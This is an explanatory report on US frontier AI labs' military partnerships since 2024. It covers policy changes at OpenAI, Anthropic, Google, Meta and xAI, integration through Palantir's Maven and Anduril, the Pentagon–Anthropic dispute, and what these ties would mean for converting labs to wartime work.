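# Frontier AI labs' defense partnerships since 2024 and how they would shape wartime conversion

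## What are the labs' defense ties, and what would wartime conversion involve?

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (owner of Facebook) and xAI (Grok), which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Before 2024, several of these companies banned or nearly banned military work. Since then they have relaxed their rules, partnered with defense companies and signed contracts with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

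Wartime conversion is the shift of a civilian company's capacity to military work during a war. The idea comes from manufacturing. In the Second World War, American car makers stopped making cars and used their plants to build tanks and aircraft. Frontier labs have no assembly lines to convert, but a government could want their models, computing power and people. Peacetime ties may make some of these much easier to get than others. European and Chinese labs also have military ties, but this account covers only US companies and the US government.

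### The companies

Palantir and Anduril often come up alongside the labs, though neither trains frontier models. Palantir sells software that combines data that an organization keeps in separate systems. Its main military product, the Maven Smart System, combines intelligence data for commanders and supports targeting. Anduril builds autonomous weapons, such as drones, and the sensors and software that guide them. Defense has been the core of both firms' business for years (Hays, 2024, *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies*). In 2024 they had military customers and software already running on military networks, which most of the labs lacked.

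The Pentagon uses the word "frontier" more loosely than the definition above. Its May 1, 2026 announcement, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, lists eight "frontier" companies, but only SpaceX, OpenAI and Google meet that definition. NVIDIA designs chips, Reflection is a start-up that builds open models, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle take part mainly as owners of data centers. The difference matters for conversion because a lab that trains on rented machines can't hand them over by itself.

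### Compute, training and inference

In the AI industry, compute means AI chips and the data centers that hold them. Labs use it for training and inference. Training builds a model by running tens of thousands of chips together for weeks or months to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, each of which occupies a few chips for seconds or minutes.

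A lab can store a trained model's weights as a file, and even a very large model fits on a handful of disks. The lab can therefore copy a model to a military data center in days and keep training the next one in its own data centers. Supplying the model uses almost none of the lab's compute, whereas the car plant couldn't build tanks and sedans on the same line.

Copying a model is quick only if the destination already has chips and an approved environment. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who use it takes much longer. For routine updates, the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9 sets a target of 30 days, with Secretary Pete Hegseth ordering his officials to put the newest models into use within that time after their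 public release.

Heavy military use could require a lot of compute for inference, but peacetime use has been light. In the first five months of GenAI.mil, its chatbot portal for the whole workforce, the Pentagon counted 1.3 million users and "tens of millions" of prompts, or fewer than 80 prompts per user. Users also set up hundreds of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, and these may use far more compute than the prompt count suggests.

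### Military networks and accreditation

The Pentagon grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, lists these grades, called Impact Levels, in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Level 2 is for public or barely sensitive information. Level 4 covers unclassified information that the law protects. Level 5 covers the part of that information that needs stronger protection, as well as unclassified national security systems. Level 6, the highest in the guide, is for classified information up to secret. Pentagon officials also refer to a Level 7, which covers top secret and other highly sensitive material, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. GenAI.mil started at Level 5.

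The networks are also divided by classification level. NIPRNet carries unclassified traffic and connects to the internet. SIPRNet carries secret information and JWICS carries top secret information, and both are cut off from outside networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*.

Accreditation is the security approval a system needs before it may run on such a network. For a commercial cloud, DISA first assesses the service and grants it a provisional authorization at a given level. The official responsible for a particular military mission then reviews the risk to that mission's data and accepts it by signing an authority to operate. The provisional authorization covers one service, not the company that sells it. A lab whose model runs inside another firm's approved cloud inherits that cloud's security controls, but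 its own software must still pass an assessment, and some part of the military must sponsor the application.

Level 6 also requires the provider to keep the entire infrastructure behind a classified service separate from everything else it runs, so the hardware can't also serve ordinary customers.

Suppose that an intelligence analyst at a combatant command, one of the military's large regional or functional headquarters, wants a summary of a week's reports on shipping in a strait. She types her question into Maven at a SIPRNet terminal. The software finds the reports she has clearance to read and sends them, with the question, over a private connection to a copy of a lab's model in a Level 6 data center. The model runs on chips there and returns the summary, and the request never reaches the lab's own servers. Real systems differ in their details, but they all need a contract that permits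 this use, an approved copy of the model, chips to run it, and people to maintain it.

### The four parts of conversion

Conversion of a lab therefore has four parts, and they can move at quite different speeds.

Permission is the legal and contractual freedom to use a model for a given military purpose. It depends on the lab's contracts and its usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do. Permission can change as soon as a contract is amended. On February 27, 2026, the same day the government turned against Anthropic over its contract terms, OpenAI amended its own contract to cover classified networks, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called that deal "definitely rushed".

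A working installation takes longer, since the model must run on the right network, be accredited, connect to military data, and have users who know how to use it. The removal of Claude from Pentagon systems gives some idea how long. In March 2026 the trade publication Capacity (2026) reported that users inside the department estimated that replacing Claude throughout their work could take up to 18 months. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had already moved and that Maven had moved months earlier. If he was right, most of the classified work moved within six and a half months. But Michael had good reason to make the change sound easy, and the replacements came from companies that already had Pentagon contracts.

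Installations also vary in quality. One official, who pays for Claude privately, told Vincent that 20 minutes of work on a home computer accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. At the time, GenAI.mil did not let the official build agents or connect the model to an inbox. The number of users is a poor measure of how much work has moved to the new tools.

A lab gives up compute, meaning the chips themselves, when it shrinks its training runs or commercial service to free machines for military work. Supplying a finished model to run on someone else's hardware doesn't count. Because of the separation rule at Level 6, a lab could not move commercial chips to secret work by changing software alone. Unclassified war work would face a lower barrier.

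Hegseth's January strategy does show interest in private computing power, since it speaks of using the "hundreds of billions" that companies are investing in AI. The labs' commitments are less clear. According to the May 1 announcement, the eight companies "will provide resources" to deploy their products on classified networks, but the Pentagon did not explain what "resources" meant. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, complained that the Pentagon had released virtually no contractual details.

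Staff are the last part of conversion. Some lab employees already work as forward-deployed engineers, who adapt the model to a customer's work from inside its organization. OpenAI's February amendment provides for such engineers, who may go as far forward as the combatant commands. They also matter to installation. According to Fortune (2026), Michael acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" while rivals had been less aggressive in sending engineers to customers. The contracts that the public has seen cover a few engineers helping soldiers use a chatbot, which is a much smaller commitment than moving a lab's research staff from commercial projects to building military systems.

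### Three kinds of tie, and a short timeline

The labs have three kinds of defense ties: rules, meaning their own usage policies and pledges; partnerships with other companies, above all Palantir and Anduril, to put models into military products; and contracts with the Pentagon. A lab can have one kind without the others. Meta opened its Llama models to defense work, but it is not among the four labs that won Pentagon contracts in July 2025 or the eight companies of May 2026. Anthropic had a partnership with Palantir and a Pentagon contract, but the government shut it out in a dispute over rules.

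The dates of President Trump's order against Anthropic and the two court rulings come from *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a research brief for Congress by Harris and Cho.

- January 2024: OpenAI deletes the ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policy.
- June 2024: Anthropic states that it is the first AI company with frontier models on classified US government networks.
- November 2024: Meta opens its Llama models to US defense work.
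- November 2024: Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announce a partnership to bring Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies.
- December 2024: OpenAI and Anduril announce a partnership on defenses against drones.
- February 2025: Google drops its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance.
- July 14, 2025: CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, announces contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling (the most it may pay) of $200 million.
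- December 2025: The Pentagon launches GenAI.mil.
- January 9, 2026: Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts, so that the military may use a model for anything the law allows.
- February 27, 2026: President Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.
- March 2026: The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal finding that shuts a supplier's products out of its systems.
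- March 2026: The Wall Street Journal reports that US Central Command has used Claude in the war with Iran despite the ban.
- May 1, 2026: The Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies for its classified networks.
- July 8, 2026: OpenAI publishes national security principles, which Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarized.
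- August 27, 2026: A federal judge in California strikes down one of two designations against Anthropic.
- September 25, 2026: A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other.
- November 20, 2026: Michael tells CNBC that Anthropic is still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an article that quotes parts of the interview.

### The question

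If a large war began, how much sooner would a lab with ties like these get permission for military work, install its models, and reassign its compute and staff than an equally capable lab with no such ties?

A lab without defense ties could put its model inside Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, both of which already hold Pentagon authorizations. AWS advertises its authorization as reusable and says it cuts the time needed to approve systems built on top. That shortcut relies on the cloud provider's earlier work. Hays reported in 2024 that Microsoft needed years of investment in special infrastructure before the Pentagon approved its cloud for OpenAI's models, and then only at the lower security levels. The new lab would still have to find a sponsor, pass its own assessment, connect to military data and win over users.

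A lab with defense ties can also lose its lead. Anthropic was on classified networks before its rivals, but by September 2026 the Pentagon had removed it from most of those networks.

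## How did the labs change their rules on military use?

The first part of conversion is permission, which a lab can grant on its own. Between January 2024 and February 2025, four of the five main labs changed their rules to permit more military use, and the fifth, xAI, had no military ban to lift. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their customers through usage policies, Google had made a pledge about its own conduct, and Meta had put its limit in the license for its downloadable models. Any lab can also sign a contract that allows one customer more than its public rules do, so those rules show only part of what the military may do with a model.

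### OpenAI

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm," including "weapons development" and "military and warfare." The version that replaced it told users not to harm themselves or others and kept weapons as an example, but dropped "military and warfare." OpenAI didn't announce the deletion, and the public learned of it from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. In its changelog, OpenAI still describes that day's update only as making the policy clearer and more specific to each service.

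Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesman, gave The Intercept a similar reason, saying the company wanted a few universal principles that users could remember. In a later email, he said OpenAI hoped to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools it was planning with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use.

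Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, expected the narrower wording to let OpenAI support the systems around a weapon, such as command and control, while claiming to have no part in weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, thought OpenAI had replaced a safety rule with a legal one. She pointed out that warfare and weapons development are often lawful, so a rule based on legal compliance forbids much less.

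OpenAI's old ban may not have stopped much informal military use. In 2023, the company refused to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and by January 2024 military personnel already seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. The ban's wording did, however, appear to rule out an official Pentagon contract.

OpenAI's latest rules are more explicit and let the company decide which national security uses to allow. *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, bans "weapons development, procurement, or use" and any national security use "without our review and approval". OpenAI can exempt particular partners for particular uses. It judges requests by its national security principles, which rule out support for mass domestic surveillance, uses of force without "appropriate human judgment", and attempts to evade legal oversight. The principles allow offensive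 operations, and allow targeting under closer scrutiny.

OpenAI also explains there that human judgment doesn't require a person to approve every action. People can instead decide in advance what type of target a system may engage, where and for how long. The red line OpenAI announced with its classified agreement in February 2026 was stricter and ruled out any use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to the text reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*. Read literally, the later principles would allow a weapon that picks its own targets within limits a commander has set.

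### Anthropic

Anthropic kept strict public rules and made its exceptions by contract. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), effective June 6, banned the design or production of weapons and "other systems designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". It also banned tracking people without their consent, including for "battlefield management applications". But the policy let Anthropic sign government contracts with different restrictions if the company judged the safeguards adequate.

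Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* described the company's first exceptions to its rules. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, for example to detect covert sabotage campaigns or give early warning of military activity. The bans on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations remained. Anthropic justified the exceptions by saying that government customers have their own missions and legal authorities, and that early warning could give diplomats time to prevent a conflict.

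Since then the general policy has become more detailed about weapons. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* bans software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and bans arming drones. *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, dates the latest update to November 12, 2026.

Meanwhile, the military's use of Claude grew well beyond the published exceptions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that by February 2026 the Pentagon was using it for operational planning and cyber operations. A month later, Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) still gave foreign intelligence analysis as its only example. The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon's contract allowed much more than the help page described.

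The help page also lists what Anthropic weighs before granting an exception: how well the model suits the task, the agency's legal authority and willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, the safeguards against misuse, and the degree of democratic oversight. Under this arrangement, Anthropic decides which military uses are acceptable.

### Google

In 2018, Google faced an outcry over its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Afterward, it didn't renew the contract and published a set of AI principles, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a post by the privacy group EPIC. Google promised in the principles not to design or deploy weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" and technologies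 whose purpose went against international law and human rights.

Google's pledge was narrower than later accounts often made it sound. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) described it as covering AI tools that could be used for weapons or surveillance. But in the document containing the pledge, Google also promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. A model that summarized supply reports for an army headquarters would probably have complied with the pledge.

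Google removed its list of forbidden applications on February 4, 2025. It promised instead to use "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with users' goals, social responsibility, and principles of international law and human rights. Google justified the change in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that "democracies should lead in AI development", and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together.

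*Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called the remaining reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That is a little harsh, since Google kept a commitment to international law. But outsiders could check a product against the old list, which is harder with the new wording because it mostly describes an internal review whose outcome Google controls.

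### Meta and xAI

Meta's license for Llama, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, prohibited military and warfare uses. In November 2024 Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, announced that US defense and national security agencies and their contractors could use the models. He argued that American open models would support the country's security and its lead in AI. Meta kept the ban for other users.

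The exception mattered less in practice than a change to ChatGPT's rules would have, because Meta can forbid a use of Llama in its license but has no technical means of stopping anyone who has downloaded the weights. A few days before Clegg's announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older Llama model.

xAI, founded in 2023, never adopted a general ban on military work. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 prohibited developing biological and chemical weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, but had no clause on military use as such. It signed its first large Pentagon contract six months later. xAI therefore had no public position to reverse, and its later Pentagon agreements presumably follow the standard terms that Hegseth ordered in January 2026.

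### The "any lawful use" directive

Hegseth's January 9 strategy turned what had been each lab's own decision into a contract requirement. The Department of War must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", he wrote, and he gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) interpreted this to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard that applies to military force in general.

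A military intelligence unit might want to use a model to map the contacts of thousands of people in the United States, using location records bought from a data broker. If the contract bans mass domestic surveillance, the lab can object, and the two sides must settle whether the project violates the ban. If the contract allows "any lawful use", the unit's lawyers decide whether the Constitution, the statutes and the department's own rules permit the project. The lab has no say in that decision, and in classified work it may never learn of the project.

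The government also writes some of the rules its lawyers apply. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't ban such weapons, and the secretary can change it without Congress. President Trump ordered an update in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026).

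In the same memorandum, Trump also told agencies to make sure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. A lab that gave up its legal veto but kept the technical ability to switch the model off would still be in breach.

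### Anthropic's two limits

In its February 2026 statement, Anthropic supported every lawful national security use except two: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, told CBS News that Anthropic already supported about 98 to 99 percent of potential applications, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no*.

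Amodei's arguments for the two limits are different. On surveillance, he argued that the law is out of date. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently nobody had time to combine them all. AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and for a whole population. "Any lawful use" would allow this wherever Congress hasn't yet forbidden it.

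Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical, so it could lapse if models and safeguards improve. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defense, but that today's models aren't reliable enough to control them and the necessary safeguards don't exist. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, and that the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

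Pentagon officials replied by calling Amodei a liar with a God complex, according to Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*. Sean Parnell, the chief Pentagon spokesman, said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But he said it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Trump's June memorandum rests on the same principle, that authority over the military runs from voters through elected and military leaders, not through suppliers. Hegseth also valued speed, and had written in January that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't fully behave as intended.

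If Parnell was right that the department didn't want the two uses, the limits wouldn't have stopped the military from doing anything it planned, which weakens the case for refusing to exclude them. He also didn't answer Amodei's concern that current law permits surveillance using purchased data. Anthropic hadn't asked to approve individual operations. The contract would have set the limits beforehand, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation.

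The Pentagon has a stronger case in a large war. Terms such as "mass" and "fully autonomous" are imprecise, and a commander can't wait while two legal teams argue over them. Amodei's figure of 98 to 99 percent is also a share of applications, which doesn't measure their importance in combat. If an enemy jams the radio links between drones and their operators, weapons that can finish an attack alone could matter far more than a share of one or two percent suggests. Military users routinely accept a manufacturer's limits on an aircraft, but a commander can exceed those limits in an emergency, while Anthropic wanted a limit that the commander couldn't override.

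Anthropic and the Pentagon both had reason to fight over uses that neither expected soon, because the outcome would decide who settles later disputes. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's final offer on February 26, and the government turned against the company the next day.

### The rules in late 2026

| Lab | Public rule | Route to military use | Limits on military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans weapons work, and national security use without approval (November 2026) | Approval case by case | Mass domestic surveillance, force without appropriate human judgment, evasion of legal oversight |
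| Anthropic | Bans weapons work, targeting software and tracking people for battlefield management (November 2026) | Tailored government contracts, though the Pentagon has designated it a supply chain risk | Mass surveillance of Americans, fully autonomous weapons |
| Google | No list of forbidden applications, a promise of oversight and due diligence (February 2025) | Pentagon agreements | General commitment to international law and human rights |
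| Meta | Llama license bans military use (exception since November 2024) | Exception for US defense agencies and their contractors | None specific to US defense users in the 2024 announcement |
| xAI | Bans developing weapons of mass destruction, with no general military clause (January 2025) | Pentagon agreements | The same ban on weapons of mass destruction |

OpenAI and Anthropic look similar in the last column, yet the Pentagon works with OpenAI and excludes Anthropic. Wording may be part of the reason. OpenAI uses the phrase "appropriate human judgment", which resembles the Pentagon's own standard for autonomous weapons, and its definition of domestic surveillance focuses on monitoring that is "unauthorized or unconstrained". Anthropic asked for limits that would apply even where the law and the Pentagon's policy allowed the use.

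### What a rule change does for speed

While a lab bans military use, the Pentagon can't properly sign a contract with it, and without a contract nobody has much reason to start installing its models. If the lab removes the ban in peacetime, the two sides won't have to negotiate that change when a war starts.

OpenAI and Google signed their military agreements months or years after loosening their rules. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in January 2024, but the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) didn't announce its contract until 18 months later, and the agreement on classified networks took about 25 months. Google signed a contract five months after dropping its weapons pledge and a classified agreement after 15. Neither side was in a great hurry in peacetime, so these intervals overstate how long the same steps would take in a war. Anthropic had stricter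 written rules than Google but reached classified networks first, because its rules had an exception for the work and it had already installed its models there.

The record supports much of the skeptical argument that the rule changes didn't matter, since any lab would drop its ban within days of a serious attack on the United States. OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" by editing a web page, Google replaced its principles in a day, and OpenAI rushed through its February amendment for classified networks. An early rule change probably saves a willing lab no more than days or weeks of negotiation.

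But not every lab will be willing. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon followed "months of negotiations", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), and continued after the war with Iran began. Anthropic might give way faster if the United States were attacked, because it would face far more pressure than it did during that war, but the dispute shows that a lab can refuse even when the government threatens to use emergency powers against it.

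After loosening their rules on military use, OpenAI and Google did much of the work of installing their models for the military between 2024 and 2026. A lab that kept its ban until a war began could delete it the same day, but would only then start that work. Loosening the rules early probably saved the two labs more time on installation than on any wartime negotiation.

That advantage lasts only as long as the permission does. OpenAI announced its latest usage policy on October 21, 2026, and the policy took effect 30 days later. OpenAI reserves the right to narrow, suspend or end a government partnership that no longer fits its principles. A lab can tighten a public policy about as quickly as it loosened one, but it can't rewrite a signed contract by itself, so an "any lawful use" clause is harder to take back.

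## How do Palantir and Anduril carry lab models into military systems?

A lab that allows military use still has to get its model onto a military network and to the people who will use it. The labs have left much of this work to integrators, companies that combine parts from several suppliers into one system and sell it to the military. Palantir and Anduril are the best-known integrators working with the labs. They usually hold the contract for the finished system, and the lab supplies one component.

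### Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon

Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a partnership on November 7, 2024, to give US intelligence and defense agencies access to the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI Platform (AIP), which connects language models to a customer's data. They described fairly ordinary desk work, such as reviewing documents, finding patterns in large data sets and helping officials with urgent decisions.

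Anthropic supplied the model, and Amazon supplied the cloud and SageMaker, an accredited service for running models. Palantir hosted the combination in an environment that DISA had already accredited at Level 6, so Claude could work with secret information. Palantir also had customers in the Pentagon, which awarded it a Maven contract worth up to $480 million in 2024 and raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion in May 2025, according to a news report that LexisNexis republished. Anthropic received its own $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, eight months after Claude became available through Palantir.

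Claude had already gone live in Palantir's AIP earlier that November. In March 2026, Mathews (2026) described Palantir in Fortune as the main channel through which the Pentagon used Claude.

### How Maven calls a model

The most detailed public account of how this works is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. It draws on public demonstrations, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents. CSIS estimated that Maven had roughly 80,000 users by spring 2026, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

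Suppose that a targeting team is looking for mobile missile launchers.

1. Data arrives from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 sources in 2024. Palantir's software combines them on one map.
2. Computer-vision models, which are separate from the language model, search the images for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each one. An analyst confirms or rejects the labels.
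3. The analyst asks a question in plain English, such as which vehicles have returned to the same site every night this week. AIP collects the relevant detections and reports, adds instructions, and sends everything to the language model as one request, called a prompt.
4. The language model returns text, perhaps a summary or a ranked list of likely launchers. AIP shows the answer on the analyst's screen or passes it to the next step of a workflow that someone built earlier.
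5. An operator chooses a target. A recommendation algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons for the strike, and the operator compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator then orders the strike through the same screen and watches the result on surveillance feeds.

Much of this worked before Claude was added. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. Claude wasn't available in Palantir's secret-level environment until November 2024, so it can't explain that gain. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, said that language models made targeting a further five times faster, but nobody outside the government can check the figure.

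Palantir says that its software doesn't make lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets. That fits the last step of the example, but by then the model's ranking may already have determined which launchers the operator looks at first. Toh and Ayoub (2026) warned in *The Business of Military AI* that operators who are supposed to verify AI-generated targets may become too willing to accept them.

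### Why Claude came first

Microsoft installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in its top secret government cloud in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024), so Claude was not the first frontier model on a classified network. Anthropic's claim to be the first AI company there can still be right, because Microsoft, not OpenAI, installed GPT-4.

Palantir had also agreed to carry OpenAI's models before it announced Claude. In August, Microsoft (2024) described a plan for Palantir to install its products, including AIP, in Microsoft's secret and top secret clouds and connect them to OpenAI's models there. The plan covered higher classification levels than the Claude announcement three months later. But in March 2026, Metz reported in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* that OpenAI's technology was not yet in use on the Pentagon's classified systems, and that Anthropic was ahead thanks to Palantir.

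Palantir worked with both labs, so a partnership with an integrator can't alone explain the difference, which probably came from the cloud host. Claude went into an accredited environment that Palantir already ran on Amazon's cloud. The Microsoft plan required Palantir to set up its products in Microsoft's cloud, and Technology Record's *Palantir and Microsoft to deploy AI for US national defence and security* described that deployment as "pending government authorisation". Fortune reported at the time that the agencies also still had to decide whether to buy.

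Claude also reached people who already used Maven every day. Their data was connected and their access approved, so they could try a language model without learning a new system. GPT-4 was available earlier in Microsoft's cloud, but agencies would have had to find a use for it and connect it to their own data.

### Replacing the model

Maven users see Palantir's interface whichever model generates the answers. In the commercial version of AIP, customers can choose a different model for each task from a list called the Model Catalog. The choice was much narrower on classified networks, and Claude supplied Maven's language features until the 2026 dispute.

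Switching the software to another model is relatively easy, but the new model must also be running on the classified network. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in spring 2026 that he couldn't simply turn on a few other models because integrating with those systems takes so much work. He complained that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor".

Palantir also had to deal with the software built around Claude. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Maven contained multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's technology. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Engineers write and test prompts for a particular model, and another model may respond differently to the same words. If a workflow expects a bare list of coordinates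 and the new model adds a sentence of explanation, the next step may fail. Engineers then have to find such failures, rewrite the prompts and test them again.

Palantir says its software is model-agnostic, meaning it works with any model. That seems a fair description of the design, but less so of the system in use in March 2026. That month, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told CNBC that its products were "integrated with Anthropic" and would probably add other models, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026).

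Most of Maven doesn't depend on the choice of model. The data feeds, map, access rules, computer vision and user's screen stay the same when the model changes. A Marine colonel said on March 20 that the Corps would use Maven without Claude, 16 days after the Pentagon's formal letter to Anthropic (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). By September, Michael told Vincent and other reporters, Maven's users had newer versions of ChatGPT, which they liked much better than Claude, and Grok, which they found much faster. He may have been comparing new models with an older Claude, but Maven did keep running while Palantir changed the model.

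### Google, NVIDIA and Palantir's other suppliers

Google's first announced role in this channel was hosting a competitor's model. Palantir's FedStart program helps other software companies get government approval by running their products inside Palantir's accredited environment. In April 2025, Google Cloud announced that FedStart would run on its servers and that Anthropic would be the first company to use the arrangement, with its Claude for Enterprise application. FedScoop reported that the companies expected to reach "millions" of federal workers within months, at Level 5 and at FedRAMP High, the strictest grade for civilian agencies' unclassified cloud services. The number of workers who ever used it isn't public. Trump issued his order against Anthropic ten months after the announcement.

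In this deal, Google supplied the cloud, Palantir supplied the approved environment, and the model was Claude, not Gemini. Later, in June 2026, Palantir announced closer links between Gemini and AIP for customers in general, without presenting them as a military product. Google has its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks, so it doesn't need Palantir to reach them.

NVIDIA's Nemotron models give Palantir more independence because they are open, so customers can inspect, adapt and run them on their own machines. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* described Palantir's plan to use them to build custom models for the US government on networks isolated from the internet. Once Palantir holds the weights, it can keep using and modifying them even if the supplier's rules or management change. Palantir would give up some quality if open models trail the best closed ones.

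### Anduril and OpenAI

Anduril and OpenAI announced a partnership on December 4, 2024, to improve defenses against drones. The work would build on Lattice, Anduril's software that combines sensor data and coordinates its machines. According to the announcement reprinted in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the companies would "explore" how OpenAI's models could combine urgent data, reduce operators' workload and help them understand what was happening around them. The models would train on Anduril's data about drone threats.

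The companies didn't say who would run the models, who would do the training, or which military contract would pay for the work. According to Engadget's *OpenAI signs deal with Palmer Luckey’s Anduril to develop military AI*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the deal covered only defense against pilotless aerial threats and therefore complied with OpenAI's rules, which still banned weapons work.

Anduril has since won a large share of the Army's counter-drone work:

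- In October 2025 the Army and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from technology companies, chose Anduril in a competition for counter-drone fire control, the software that aims and directs weapons, as Ames (2025), in *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*, reported.
- In a deal signed that November, Lattice took on sensor fusion and automated fire control for a mobile air defense program, according to Janes.
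- In March 2026 a Pentagon task force picked Lattice as its common counter-drone command software. PJ Media's *America Steps Up Drone Defense With New Tracking System* (2026) quoted the official release, which put the first order at $87 million, under an Army agreement that may reach $20 billion.

Anduril holds all three roles, and no counter-drone product built on an OpenAI model appears to have been announced. The two companies may have built something in secret, or the exploration may have produced nothing.

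The technical problem is also harder than Maven's. An analyst can wait half a minute for a summary of a week's reports, but a crew facing an incoming drone may not be able to. An enemy can jam the link to a distant data center, so the model may have to run on small computers near the weapon. Engineers have to shrink a general chatbot, train it on radar tracks and test it with live equipment before crews can use it this way.

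Another OpenAI model may end up in drones through a different integrator. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for technology that lets commanders direct drone swarms. Toh and Ayoub report that one successful entry, led by the software company Applied Intuition, plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into machine-readable instructions. This task is narrower than fire control and easier to test separately.

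### Anduril and Meta

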